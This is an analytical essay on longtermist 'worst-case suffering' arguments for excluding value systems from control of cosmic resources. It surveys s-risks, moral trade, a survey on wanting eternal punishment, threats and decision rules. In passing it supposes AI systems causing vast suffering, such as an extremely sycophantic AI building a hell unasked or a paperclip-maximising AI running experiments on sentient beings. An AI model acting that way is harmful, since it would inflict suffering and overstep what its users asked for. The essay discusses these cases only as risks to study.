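# Worst-case suffering arguments that would exclude nearly every value system from the future

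## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A worst-case suffering argument holds that a set of values should control no part of the long-term future if it might lead to suffering on an astronomical scale. The argument belongs to a debate within longtermism, the ethical view that gives great weight to effects on the very distant future. The debate is about who or what should control the stars, planets and energy that a spacefaring civilisation could reach. Most people in it would want to keep those resources from a few abhorrent groups. But almost any set of values, given enough resources, has some small chance of leading to a terrible outcome. Someone who considers only or mainly the worst possible outcome therefore has grounds to exclude nearly everyone, perhaps including themselves.

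### Dividing the future

The universe is large, and people with rival ideals often want different parts of it, so they need not fight over all of it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example. Most people in a future society hold fairly ordinary moral views, and one galaxy gives them room for almost everything they value. A smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that a world is better the greater its sum of well-being, so each additional galaxy matters as much to them as the first. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, and each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

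In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gave the name "moral trade" to any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria worries most about farm animals, while her friend Paul worries about poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty, and in return Paul gives up meat.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent very large amounts of future suffering, gives a numerical example of such gains. Deep ecologists want to protect wild nature, and animal welfarists want to relieve the suffering of wild animals. If they fight and the winner takes everything, each side has an expected value of 50. If the welfarists instead use only the methods that disturb the ecologists' values least, each side gets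 60 for certain. Similar gains should be available whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites.

*Stratified Utopia* extends the idea to the whole cosmos, with ordinary values governing the nearby resources and exotic values governing the distant ones. It puts the likelihood of something like this at about 5 percent. Resources would have to go to whoever valued them most, and ordinary and exotic values would need to have comparable influence and still favor different resources at the time of the division. The settlement would also have to last.

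### Why some would get nothing

A settlement like this assumes that each party can live with what the others do on their own territory. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series on "otherness and control in the age of AGI", asks how far that tolerance should go. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on making paperclips. He finds nothing to object to in them by ordinary liberal standards, although he would consider a universe turned almost entirely into paperclips a catastrophic waste. He does not extend the same tolerance to sadists who want to use their backyards as torture chambers, or to people who demand to own suffering slaves. Liberal societies already set a similar limit by forbidding parents to torture their children, even in the privacy of their own homes.

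*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) examines the proposal that all living humans should have equal representation in a long collective deliberation about the future. One argument for the proposal is that a wide range of viewpoints improves the odds of finding sound moral principles. Another is that even if only a minority held the best view, it could reach a good outcome through trade. Neither argument applies well to fanatics, who are already certain and want to fix their values in place for good, and many of whom regard any bargain as betrayal. Some of their aims, such as the Nazi aim of eliminating all Jews, also leave nothing to bargain over. Fanatical regimes rule only a small part of the world's population today, which is some comfort, but in the far future even a small minority could cause astronomical suffering if it controlled 1 percent of the accessible universe.

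The same work includes a survey of adults in six countries, with 1,084 respondents left after screening. One item was the statement that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. The main count included only respondents who agreed, who separately chose "forever" as how long the most evil people should spend in unbearable pain, and who thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. They made up 11–14 percent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Answers to strange hypotheticals are weak evidence of what anyone would actually do, and online samples don't represent whole countries. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that only a few dictators want eternal punishment.

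Even so, the survey does not call for stripping fanatics of all power. It warns that such absolutism would itself risk conflict, and it notes that a system of government could give many groups a voice while still restricting which outcomes are permissible.

### Terms

The argument is about excluding value systems from the future, which means giving them no share of its resources. A value system here is a set of final aims (things that someone wants for their own sake) that would guide the use of resources, and a person, a group or a machine can hold one. Its share is the part of the future's resources that its holders would control, which could be anything from a single star system to most of the galaxies within reach. A sect that owns a galaxy but may not torture anyone there is restricted but not excluded, because it still has a share.

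Astronomical suffering is suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of such suffering. The standard definition, from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), is a risk of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering. The comparison includes only suffering that our actions could affect, since suffering beyond anyone's influence may dwarf the rest.

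The qualifier makes the standard relative. The same catastrophe may count as an s-risk for someone who expects little other suffering in the future, but not for someone who already expects a great deal. The comparison is only with other suffering, not with the amount of happiness or the size of the population. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. This is an s-risk even though there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. It is not an existential risk, the older and better-known category, which covers events that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

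In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni writes that factory farming is plausibly the source of a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, and that about 70 billion land animals were being killed for meat each year by 2020. At that rate, reaching 10^25 would take about 140 trillion years. So a civilisation could be happy almost everywhere and still contain a catastrophe with no precedent on Earth. This matters for exclusion because a value system can carry an s-risk even if most people would consider the future it would bring about overwhelmingly good.

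Whether a person judges a future to be good depends on how they compare suffering with happiness. On a suffering-focused view, reducing suffering, or at least intense suffering, is a much higher moral priority than other goals. DiGiovanni distinguishes views on which suffering weighs more, so that only a much greater amount of good can make up for it, from views that give some forms of suffering lexical priority, so that preventing them comes before any amount of other good. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, and they can accept a small chance of disaster for the sake of a very happy future that is likely.

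The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the term "normative exchange rate" for how much happiness a person thinks it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Suppose someone expects the future to contain a thousand times as much happiness as suffering. If their exchange rate is 1, or even 100, they should be glad of that future, but at 10,000 they should think it worse than nothing.

### The argument in four steps

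The argument then runs as follows.

1. Nearly every value system, if it controlled vast resources, would have some chance above zero of causing astronomical suffering.
2. A value system with such a chance should be excluded, if the worst case decides the matter or if suffering weighs heavily enough against everything else.
3. So nearly every value system should be excluded.
4. The value system of the person making the judgement is among them.

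Premise 1 is an empirical claim about what could happen when someone acts on a set of aims with the resources of many stars. The suffering could come from cruelty, carelessness or an attempt at something good that goes slightly wrong, and any probability above zero is enough to satisfy the premise. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends a stronger claim about a narrower class of cases. It argues that extremely powerful agents with alien values and no compassion might cause vast suffering in many separate ways. Each may be improbable even though the chance that at least one of them happens is fairly high. For example, ten independent routes at 1 percent each give a combined chance of a little under 10 percent. Premise 1 extends this reasoning from uncompassionate agents to nearly everybody, at much lower probabilities.

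Premise 2 contains two different ideas, and a person needs only one of them to reach step 3. "The worst case decides" is a rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. Someone could adopt it whatever they cared about, and in its purest form the probability of the worst case makes no difference. "Suffering weighs heavily enough" is a claim about value. A person who accepts it may still multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and will then exclude a value system only if the weight on suffering is large enough to offset the small chance of the worst case. Forethought reasons similarly about threats, arguing that if bad things count for much more than good things, most of the value of the future could be lost even if only a small fraction of its resources went into carrying out threats.

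Step 3 follows from premise 1 and either half of premise 2. Step 4 is also partly empirical. The word "nearly" in premise 1 allows exceptions, and step 4 adds that the judge's own value system is not one of them.

Suppose a reader is firmly convinced that a regime that wants to torture its enemies forever should not get even one star. Her reason is that the suffering would be so vast that no benefit elsewhere could justify the risk. She then considers a religious movement that has no such plan but believes in hell. She thinks there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that its members' descendants would decide to build one, and by her own reasoning no benefit could justify that risk either. The same reasoning would exclude the paperclip makers, who are harmless people but have never asked whether the machines in their factories could suffer. It would also exclude her own neighbours, who would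 like to fill empty planets with forests and animals but haven't thought much about how wild animals live. It would even exclude people who want only to create happy minds, because they might get the design slightly wrong.

By now she is refusing people whose aims she admires. She rejected the regime because of what it wanted and the others because of what might happen, but the reason she gave at the start applies to all of them. The last candidate is her own value system, which puts preventing suffering first. To act on it, she would have to rely on successors and machines that could fail or change, and rivals might hurt others to put pressure on her. She can't honestly put the chance of disaster at zero, so she excludes her own value system too.

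This version of the argument is reconstructed from several literatures, and none of the writers named above puts the four steps together. The first premise generalises from research on s-risks. The two halves of the second premise come from decision theory and moral philosophy. The idea of value systems holding shares of the cosmos comes from work on moral trade and on governing the far future.

Carlsmith comes closest to the conclusion, but through a different argument. In a thought experiment he discusses, a team of programmers can decide whose wishes an extremely powerful AI will carry out. He asks why they should include all of humanity but leave out AI systems that have different values and morally important interests. One possible answer is that giving those systems influence would make the future worse by the programmers' standards. He replies that the same could be said of many humans,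 and that in the limit the programmers might end up empowering only themselves. Because this reasoning excludes others for having different values from the programmers, it never excludes the programmers' own values. Someone who instead excludes value systems for risking astronomical suffering might have to exclude their own.

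## How almost any value system could come to cause vast suffering

The argument's first premise is that nearly every value system, given vast resources, would have some chance of causing astronomical suffering. The size of that chance depends on how the suffering would arise. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, an essay against dismissing s-risks, uses a classification from the researcher Tobias Baumann. Suffering is agential if someone inflicts it on purpose, incidental if it is a side effect of pursuing something else, and natural if no agent is involved. Natural suffering happens no matter who owns a galaxy, so it gives little reason to exclude anyone in particular. But people with harmless aims can still contribute to deliberate cruelty if bargaining leads someone to carry out a threat, or if their share of the resources passes to others who want something different.

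### Suffering as the goal

The most direct route to vast suffering starts with someone who wants others to suffer. *David Althaus's Shortform* separates two motives for this. Sadists enjoy hurting people. Fanatics may believe that hurting wrongdoers is morally good, and they may count everyone outside their movement as a wrongdoer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which Althaus co-wrote and which came out in February 2026, develops the second motive at length.

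Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, but they want to punish fairly few people and don't want the punishment to be extreme or permanent. Fanaticism can remove both limits. Advanced AI could then remove the practical limits by letting a regime torture enormous numbers of people indefinitely with few resources. The torture might continue even after the regime has punished its original enemies. In a purity spiral, members of a movement prove their loyalty by proposing ever harsher punishments and by widening the definition of an enemy, which creates new people to punish.

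Religious belief in hell is an obvious but limited worry, because Christianity and Islam reserve the judgement of souls for God, and most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. The danger comes from people who misread their own religion. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that believers have often tried to make prophecies come true, as ISIS did when it fought hard over Dabiq, which one tradition names as the site of an apocalyptic battle. More speculatively, an extremely sycophantic AI could build a hell without being asked, because its user expects one to exist.

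Only a minority of value systems contain any of this. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader objected that the Mongols conquered an empire without thinking their enemies evil. The reply was that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and could in principle be open to trade. That seems right, but a conqueror can still cause vast suffering in other ways.

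### How many people want eternal punishment

The six-country survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* was meant to measure how common such wishes are. The team surveyed 3,082 adults and kept 1,084 of them, about 35 percent. Respondents had to pass two attention checks, report that they had answered honestly and give a valid age. They also stated what share of people deserve extremely happy lives and, later, what share deserve unbearable pain forever. To ensure these answers were roughly consistent, the team dropped anyone whose two figures added up to more than 110 percent.

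Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale, and a rating of five or more counted as agreement. One was the statement about creating hell if it didn't exist. Another was that they would, if they could, create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The third was that the world should have such a system. Like the main count, the table includes only people who also chose "forever" and condemned at least 1 percent of humanity.

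| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

Most of the Chinese respondents were atheists or agnostics, so religious belief can't be the whole explanation. More than half of all respondents thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7 percent or more.

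Wanting to create hell had a rank correlation of 0.25 with sadism, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It also correlated with several items about fanaticism, at 0.26 to 0.37. The highest correlation was with the statement that society should always enforce the respondent's core beliefs, whether or not people agree with them. These correlations are modest, so many people who want a hell may be neither sadists nor fanatics.

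There are good reasons to doubt the percentages. The team suspects that some people who rushed through the survey used the statements to express disapproval of evil people. Many answers were also inconsistent. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 percent agreed and also chose "forever", and only 10.5 percent met all the conditions. Only 13 percent of the original Pakistani sample had passed the filters, the lowest rate of any country. Careless answers, rather than milder views, may therefore explain why Pakistan's result is close to those of the US and the UK.

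The recruitment platform also made a difference. Among Americans recruited through one online platform, 39 percent were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent on another, which is much closer to the national figure. Translation may have changed what some questions meant. However, a stricter sample of 748 people gave similar, though somewhat less retributive, results. The questions were hypothetical, but the team argues that if a powerful AI carries out whatever its user asks for, acting on a preference may become about as easy as ticking a box.

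Even perfect data of this kind would describe individuals, and we would need to know much more to estimate a probability for a whole tradition. Suppose that 12 percent of a tradition's members sincerely want an eternal hell. If one randomly picked member gets absolute power, the chance that this person wants a hell is 12 percent. If a council of 101 randomly picked members decides by majority vote, and each votes independently, the chance that the supporters of hell win is less than one in a billion billion. Neither model is realistic, because people who seize power may be crueller than average and council members influence each other. But the same survey result is compatible with both numbers, so we can't use it to estimate how likely Christians, Muslims or Chinese atheists would be to build a hell if they controlled a galaxy.

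### Suffering as a by-product

Far more value systems could cause suffering as a side effect than have it as a goal. Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) describes several ways this could happen even if humans stay in control. People who love nature might make other planets habitable and fill them with animals, many of which would die painfully soon after birth. Scientists might simulate evolution on thousands of imaginary planets, in enough detail that the simulated animals feel pain. Military planners might simulate battles in similar detail. Large AI systems might also rely on "suffering subroutines", component programs similar enough to the pain processes in our brains that they suffer.

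A value system could cause such suffering without any interest in minds. Tomasik considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it is generally intelligent, it will also want to do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures. It will also need a great many robots to run its mines and factories, and some of them may be sentient.

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. He leaves out happiness and any compromises that people worried about suffering might reach with everyone else. One of his reasons is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more intelligent computation. Total suffering would then rise unless hardly any of that computation involved suffering. He thinks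 it would probably rise even if every planet within reach already had suffering animals and the colonists were committed to helping them.

This is one person's estimate of whether suffering would increase, not of whether it would reach an astronomical scale. But in a population of cosmic size, suffering can qualify as an s-risk even if it affects only a very small proportion of beings. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of 10^35 happy beings, one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones was enough.

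Althaus is more hopeful about suffering that is only a by-product of what people value. Someone who values a wilderness doesn't value the pain in it, and might let others remove the pain if the wilderness stayed intact, especially in exchange for something. He also points out that wild animal suffering would become an s-risk only if people spread it to other star systems and refused every attempt to relieve it. Forethought makes a similar point about digital minds. If it is cheap to treat them well, a minority who care about them could pay the indifferent majority to do so.

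There is some evidence that the majority would not be entirely indifferent, though I wouldn't rely on it heavily. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) includes a 2023 survey question about what humanity should do if a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, develops the capacity to suffer. About 68 percent agreed that we must make sure not to cause unnecessary suffering, and 57 percent agreed that we must pay more attention to the models' welfare.

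A value system that opposes only "unnecessary" suffering could still allow a lot of it, because a suffering subroutine that does useful work may look necessary to the people who profit from it. Tomasik compares this to eating meat, which many brilliant people do even though they know what farm animals go through.

Paying to prevent suffering also works only if somebody notices it. Forethought observes that chickens can't organise or go on strike, and that designers could make digital minds that never complain. Nobody would pay to relieve the suffering of a mind they took to be ordinary software.

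### Threats that someone carries out

Two parties who would cause no suffering if left alone might still cause it by bargaining. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she spends them on things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she follows through, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably think the world worse than if Alice had never been there.

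Alice doesn't need to be cruel to threaten animal suffering. She chooses it because Bob hates it, so the content of the threat depends on his values rather than hers. Nearly everyone objects to some kind of suffering, which makes it an obvious thing to threaten.

If a threat succeeds, Alice doesn't have to carry it out. The suffering comes when bargaining fails, for instance because Bob thinks she is bluffing when she has already committed herself. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* draws on research into the causes of war to argue that fanatics make such failures more likely. They tend to overestimate their chances of winning, and they treat some issues as too sacred for compromise. People also believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. For example, someone a fanatic considers evil has much more reason to believe a death threat from him than an offer of help.

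Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small amount of this could ruin the future on many moral views. The simplest case is a view on which bad things count for much more than good ones. The same arithmetic applies if bad things are simply much cheaper to produce. Suppose that a galaxy spent on carrying out threats is k times as bad as a galaxy spent well is good, and that a fraction f of all galaxies goes to threats. The value of the whole is then proportional to

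(1 − f) − kf,

which reaches zero when f = 1/(1 + k). If k is 1, half of all galaxies would have to go to threats before the future was worth nothing. If k is 99, 1 percent would be enough, and if k is 9,999, one galaxy in ten thousand.

A less obvious case is a view that puts a ceiling on goodness, so that beyond some point more happy galaxies add nothing. It then matters whether people add up goods and bads together or separately. In one example, there are a million galaxies, of which 1,000 go to threats. Each good galaxy adds one point, each bad one subtracts one, and the ceiling is 100 points.

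- Someone who counts them together subtracts 1,000 from 999,000 and gets 998,000. This is far above the ceiling, so the future scores the full 100.
- Someone who counts them separately applies the ceiling to the goods alone, which gives 100, and then subtracts 1,000 for the bads. The future scores −900, although 99.9 percent of the galaxies went to good uses.

If badness is also capped at 100 points, the second person gets zero, because a large enough civilisation reaches both limits. On views with no ceiling, Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether the future would be mostly great even if bads don't weigh heavily, partly because such views have less to gain from trading with each other.

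All of these results depend on executed threats taking up "a small but meaningful fraction" of resources, and the essay gives no estimate of how likely that is. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the subject in depth. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, but they aren't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that it would last.

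The threat route also makes it awkward to judge value systems one at a time, because a threat takes at least two parties. If Alice is willing to torture animals as a bargaining tactic, there is a fair case for keeping resources from her. Bob contributes to the threat only by caring about animals, but a rule against any value system whose presence might lead to vast suffering would exclude him too.

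### Values that change or change hands

Tomasik doubts that those who hold a share of the future would keep the values they started with. An AI or a post-human society that repeatedly redesigns itself may fail to preserve its original goals. He also cites the researcher Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even an AI in full control of Earth might face pressure to compete with extraterrestrials and hurriedly build successors whose goals it couldn't fully check. In one calculation, Tomasik assumes a 50 percent chance that uncompassionate forces, rather than human values, end up controlling Earth's expansion into space, and he suspects that this figure is too low.

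Moorhouse and MacAskill give another reason to expect values to change. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People today have done little moral reflection and can't yet redesign their own minds. Their descendants may do a great deal of both, so their values could end up much further apart. Competition could also decide the outcome without anyone choosing it, and some ideas may spread because they are catchy rather than right.

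Capture can be much quicker than drift. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust, and the Nazis came to power in a democracy. Readers of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued about whether liberal values offer much protection. An Indonesian sociologist pointed to the anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. Althaus agreed that the United States bears substantial responsibility but regards its conduct as a betrayal of liberal principles. He added that liberal democracies have courts, elections and a free press, which help them correct such failures. Another reader replied that communists make the same kind of excuse for Stalin.

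Althaus has a good case that some systems go wrong less often and recover faster. But the premise requires only that people who profess liberal values sometimes do terrible things, which nobody in the exchange denied. It can be true even if liberal values are less dangerous than Stalinist ones.

Drift and capture extend the premise to nearly everyone. However gentle a value system is, its share of the future could pass to people who are cruel, careless or willing to make threats. Locking values in permanently would prevent drift, but fanatics want to do exactly that with theirs. Dividing power among many parties would limit the damage if one of them went bad, but it would also create more parties who could threaten each other. The size of the risk depends at least as much on institutions as on values, so the same creed might be fairly safe under a constitution that works but dangerous under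 a dysfunctional one.

### Possible, not ruled out, or likely

Having a story like these for every value system does not give the premise strong support. Suppose a community of pacifists receives a galaxy, and their distant descendants build a hell in it. The story is conceivable because it contains no contradiction, but we learn nothing about the pacifists from that.

A careful person would also give the story a probability above zero. If she put it at exactly zero, the ordinary rules of probability would prevent any evidence from changing her mind, and she has no grounds for that much confidence. But the same reasoning applies to nearly any coherent story, including one in which the descendants of torturers become saints. She would assign a nonzero probability before learning anything about the people involved, so it is a sign of her open-mindedness.

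Evidence that the probability is a particular size has to come from somewhere else, such as a mechanism that already operates. The Center for Reducing Suffering uses such evidence to argue that s-risks as a whole are too likely to ignore. It argues that cruelty and indifference have already caused suffering on a huge scale, most clearly in war and factory farming, and that new technology and larger populations could multiply it. The Center concedes that nobody can calculate a precise probability. Whether it is ever reasonable to treat a tiny probability as zero is a separate dispute.

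By this standard, the routes differ greatly. By-product suffering has the best support, because factory farming already shows how an economy can produce suffering that hardly anyone wants. Even if Tomasik's 70 percent estimate were ten times too high, the probability would still be 7 percent, though it should be discounted further because suffering could increase without becoming astronomical. Executed threats have a plausible mechanism, but these sources contain no published estimate of their probability. The pacifists' hell would require several unlikely events. If there were a 1 percent chance that the descendants adopt a retributive creed, a 1 percent chance that this creed comes to demand eternal torment, and a 1 percent chance that nobody then stops them, the overall probability would be one in a million. These numbers are invented, but the overall probability falls quickly with each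 unlikely step, whatever the exact figures.

This also limits the argument that many small risks add up. Ten routes at 1 percent each make a substantial total. But if one route has a probability of 5 percent, a separate one-in-a-million route raises the total to about 5.0001 percent, and a thousand such routes would add only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Most of the evidence is also about the future as a whole. Tomasik's estimate is for space colonisation in general, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's case is for s-risks from every source, so neither can simply be applied to the pacifists or anyone else who might receive a share. For nearly all value systems, we can be confident only that the probability of their causing vast suffering is above zero. That is enough for someone who ignores probabilities to exclude them, but someone who weighs probabilities would need to know much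 more about each one.

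## What worst-case rules say about exclusion

Two people can agree on how likely each value system is to cause vast suffering and still disagree about which ones to exclude, because they use different rules for choosing under uncertainty. A worst-case rule is any decision rule that gives weight only to the worst possible outcomes, gives them priority over other outcomes, or greatly increases their weight. The probability of disaster makes no difference under some of these rules, while under others a tenfold change in it can determine which value systems are excluded.

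### Three value systems

Suppose a judge must decide whether to give a share of the future to each of three value systems.

- A is a retributive regime, with a probability of 0.2 of causing astronomical suffering.
- B is an ordinary mixed tradition, with a probability of 0.001.
- C is a compassionate, suffering-focused view, with a probability of 0.00001.

Call this probability p. A share of size s is worth +s if things go well and −ks if the system that holds it causes astronomical suffering, where k is the ratio of how bad a ruined galaxy is to how good a flourishing one is. An unused share is worth 0.

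All the figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that an unused share is worth 0. Someone who thinks an empty galaxy is a terrible waste would value it below 0, and an unused galaxy might not stay unused. The example also counts A's good outcome as equal to C's, which overrates a regime that exists to punish people. It also leaves out every outcome between success and catastrophe.

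### Giving suffering extra weight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the orthodox decision rule, which is to maximise expected utility. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the one with the highest total. A suffering-focused person can adapt the rule by multiplying each unit of suffering by a weight, w. This is a reconstruction, since the orthodox rule has no separate weight for suffering.

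The suffering-weighted expected value of a share is then

(1 − p)s − pwks.

The share is worse than nothing if this is below 0, which happens when pwk is greater than 1 − p. Rearranging gives

p > 1/(1 + wk).

The right-hand side is the exclusion threshold, the probability of astronomical suffering above which the rule excludes a value system. It has the same form as the break-even fraction for executed threats, but it is a probability rather than a share of galaxies.

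The table gives the expected value of each unit of share. The rule excludes a system wherever the figure is negative.

| wk | Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.998 | 0.99998 |
| 100 | about 0.01 | −19.2 | 0.899 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | about 0.0001 | −1,999 | −9.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 | −199,999 | −999 | −9.0 |

The rule excludes none of the three at wk = 1, only A at 100, both A and B at 10,000, and all three at 1,000,000.

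The exact turning points are 4 for A, 999 for B and 99,999 for C. Between 4 and 999, the rule keeps out the regime and lets in the others, as most people would want. Above 999, it starts to produce overexclusion, in which a rule meant to bar a few abhorrent value systems bars nearly all value systems. But the turning points are only as reliable as the probabilities. If B had a 1 in 100 chance of causing astronomical suffering, its turning point would fall from 999 to 99.

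Which systems are excluded depends only on the product of w and k. One person might think a galaxy of torment is 10,000 times as bad as a happy galaxy is good, and give suffering no extra weight beyond that. Another might set both numbers at 100. The product is 10,000 in both cases, so they exclude the same systems despite their different moral views.

The threshold does not depend on the size of the share. At wk = 100, giving A one star has an expected value of −19.2 stars' worth of good, and giving it a galaxy, −19.2 galaxies' worth. The smaller gift does less harm, but it is still worse than giving A nothing. So a judge who refuses A a galaxy on these grounds can't offer it a single star as a compromise.

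This result depends on value being proportional to resources, which expected utility theory doesn't require. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even someone who cares only about total welfare could let utility rise more slowly than welfare does. Some people also have little use for more space, like the majority who were content with the Milky Way. Suppose B's members get 20 units of good from one galaxy and nothing from any others, and that wk is 10,000. Each galaxy they control carries an expected 10 units of weighted suffering. B is then about 10 units worse than nothing with three galaxies but about 10 units better with one, so a smaller share would make B better than nothing.

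The threshold also compares each system only with leaving its share unused. If the judge could give the share to another system instead, she would have to compare the systems with each other, and C has the highest figure in every row of the table. A judge who maximised expected value would therefore give everything to C even at wk = 1, with no special concern about the worst case, as long as she believed that the three good outcomes are equally good and that value is proportional to resources.

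### Looking only at the worst outcome

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres, 2021) attributes the rule to Wald and compares following it to playing a zero-sum game against Nature. John Rawls built his theory of justice on a version of maximin, while John Harsanyi's rival theory is based on treating unknown possibilities as equally likely.

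In the example, the worst outcome of giving a share to A, B or C is −ks, and the worst outcome of leaving it unused is 0. Maximin therefore excludes all three, even though A is 20,000 times as likely as C to cause a catastrophe. C would still be excluded if its probability were one in a trillion or if k were very small, because any loss is worse than 0.

Maximin makes more sense for someone who has no idea what the probabilities are. Peres discusses three other rules for that situation, and they can also be applied to the example.

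- Laplace's principle of insufficient reason gives each outcome the same probability. A share is then worth 0.5s − 0.5ks, which is negative if k is greater than 1.
- Savage's minimax regret minimises the most that the judge could later wish she had chosen differently. If she leaves the share unused, she may regret missing out on s. If she gives it away, she may regret causing a loss of ks. So she should leave it unused if k is greater than 1.
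- Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, with a number h between 0 and 1 for the judge's optimism. The share is worth hs − (1 − h)ks, so she should withhold it unless h is greater than k/(1 + k). If k is 99, she has to put more than 99 percent of the weight on the best outcome.

None of these rules can separate the regime from the other two, because the three systems differ only in their probabilities. A judge who says nobody can know such probabilities may be right, but she then has no basis in this example for excluding A while admitting B.

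Maximin can also produce the opposite result. Suppose the judge can't leave any resources unused and must divide them all among the three systems. Whatever she chooses, every system that receives resources might fail, so the worst outcome is that all the resources go to producing suffering. This is true whether she gives everything to A, gives everything to C, or divides the resources equally. All the options therefore tie, and maximin doesn't exclude any of the systems, even the regime.

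The same tie occurs if someone cruel might take the unused resources, because leaving a share unused then has a terrible worst case too. To avoid the tie, the judge would have to show that some value systems have milder worst cases than others. That is hard if someone else could seize any share, or if its holders' descendants could want something completely different. In practice, maximin is likely to exclude either everyone or no one, depending on whether there is a perfectly safe alternative.

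### Breaking ties with the next-worst outcome

Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that maximin is indifferent between any two gambles with the same minimum. Leximin is meant to fix this by comparing the next-worst outcomes when the worst ones tie, and continuing upward until it finds a difference. Maskin sets out the properties that characterise this rule when the chooser knows nothing about the probabilities in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*.

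Leximin is little help to a judge without probabilities in deciding who should rule alone. Suppose there are three units of resources. Whether A or C controls all of them, the possible outcomes are −3k and +3. The worst outcomes tie and so do the next-worst, so leximin ranks the two options equally.

When the judge compares a sole ruler with an equal division, the answer depends on how she counts outcomes. An equal division has four possible outcomes: all three systems fail (−3k), two fail (1 − 2k), one fails (2 − k), or none does (+3). If she counts each distinct outcome once, the next-worst outcome is +3 for a sole ruler and 1 − 2k for the division, so she prefers a sole ruler, and A would do as well as C. If she instead counts the eight combinations of success and failure among the three systems, a sole ruler produces −3k in four of them and the division in only one, so she prefers the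 division. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no obvious reason to prefer either way of counting.

Easwaran also describes a leximin that uses probabilities. If two options have the same worst outcome, it prefers the one that makes that outcome less likely. This separates C from A as sole rulers. However, it uses probabilities only to break ties, and an unused share worth 0 doesn't tie with a possible loss of 3k. If the judge can leave the resources unused, leximin excludes all three systems, as maximin does.

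### Making the worst outcome as unlikely as possible

Another option is to minimise the probability of disaster, as Roy's approach to choosing an investment portfolio does. *Comment* (2009), a short note on "safety first" investing, contrasts this with Markowitz's approach, which maximises the investor's expected utility.

Longtermists have discussed a similar rule. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok", a rule of thumb for doing good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, object that it assumes a strongly bimodal future, in which outcomes cluster into two groups with little in between. The example of A, B and C makes the same assumption. This makes such a rule look simpler than it is, because in a more realistic future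 the judge would have to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster.

Even in the example, she has to decide how much must be lost before an outcome counts as the worst. Suppose the systems fail independently and she is choosing among three ways of dividing all the resources. The table gives the chance of disaster for each division under three definitions.

| Resources that go to causing suffering | C alone | B and C, half each | A, B and C, a third each |
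|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 5 |
| At least two thirds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 5,000 |
| All | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 million |

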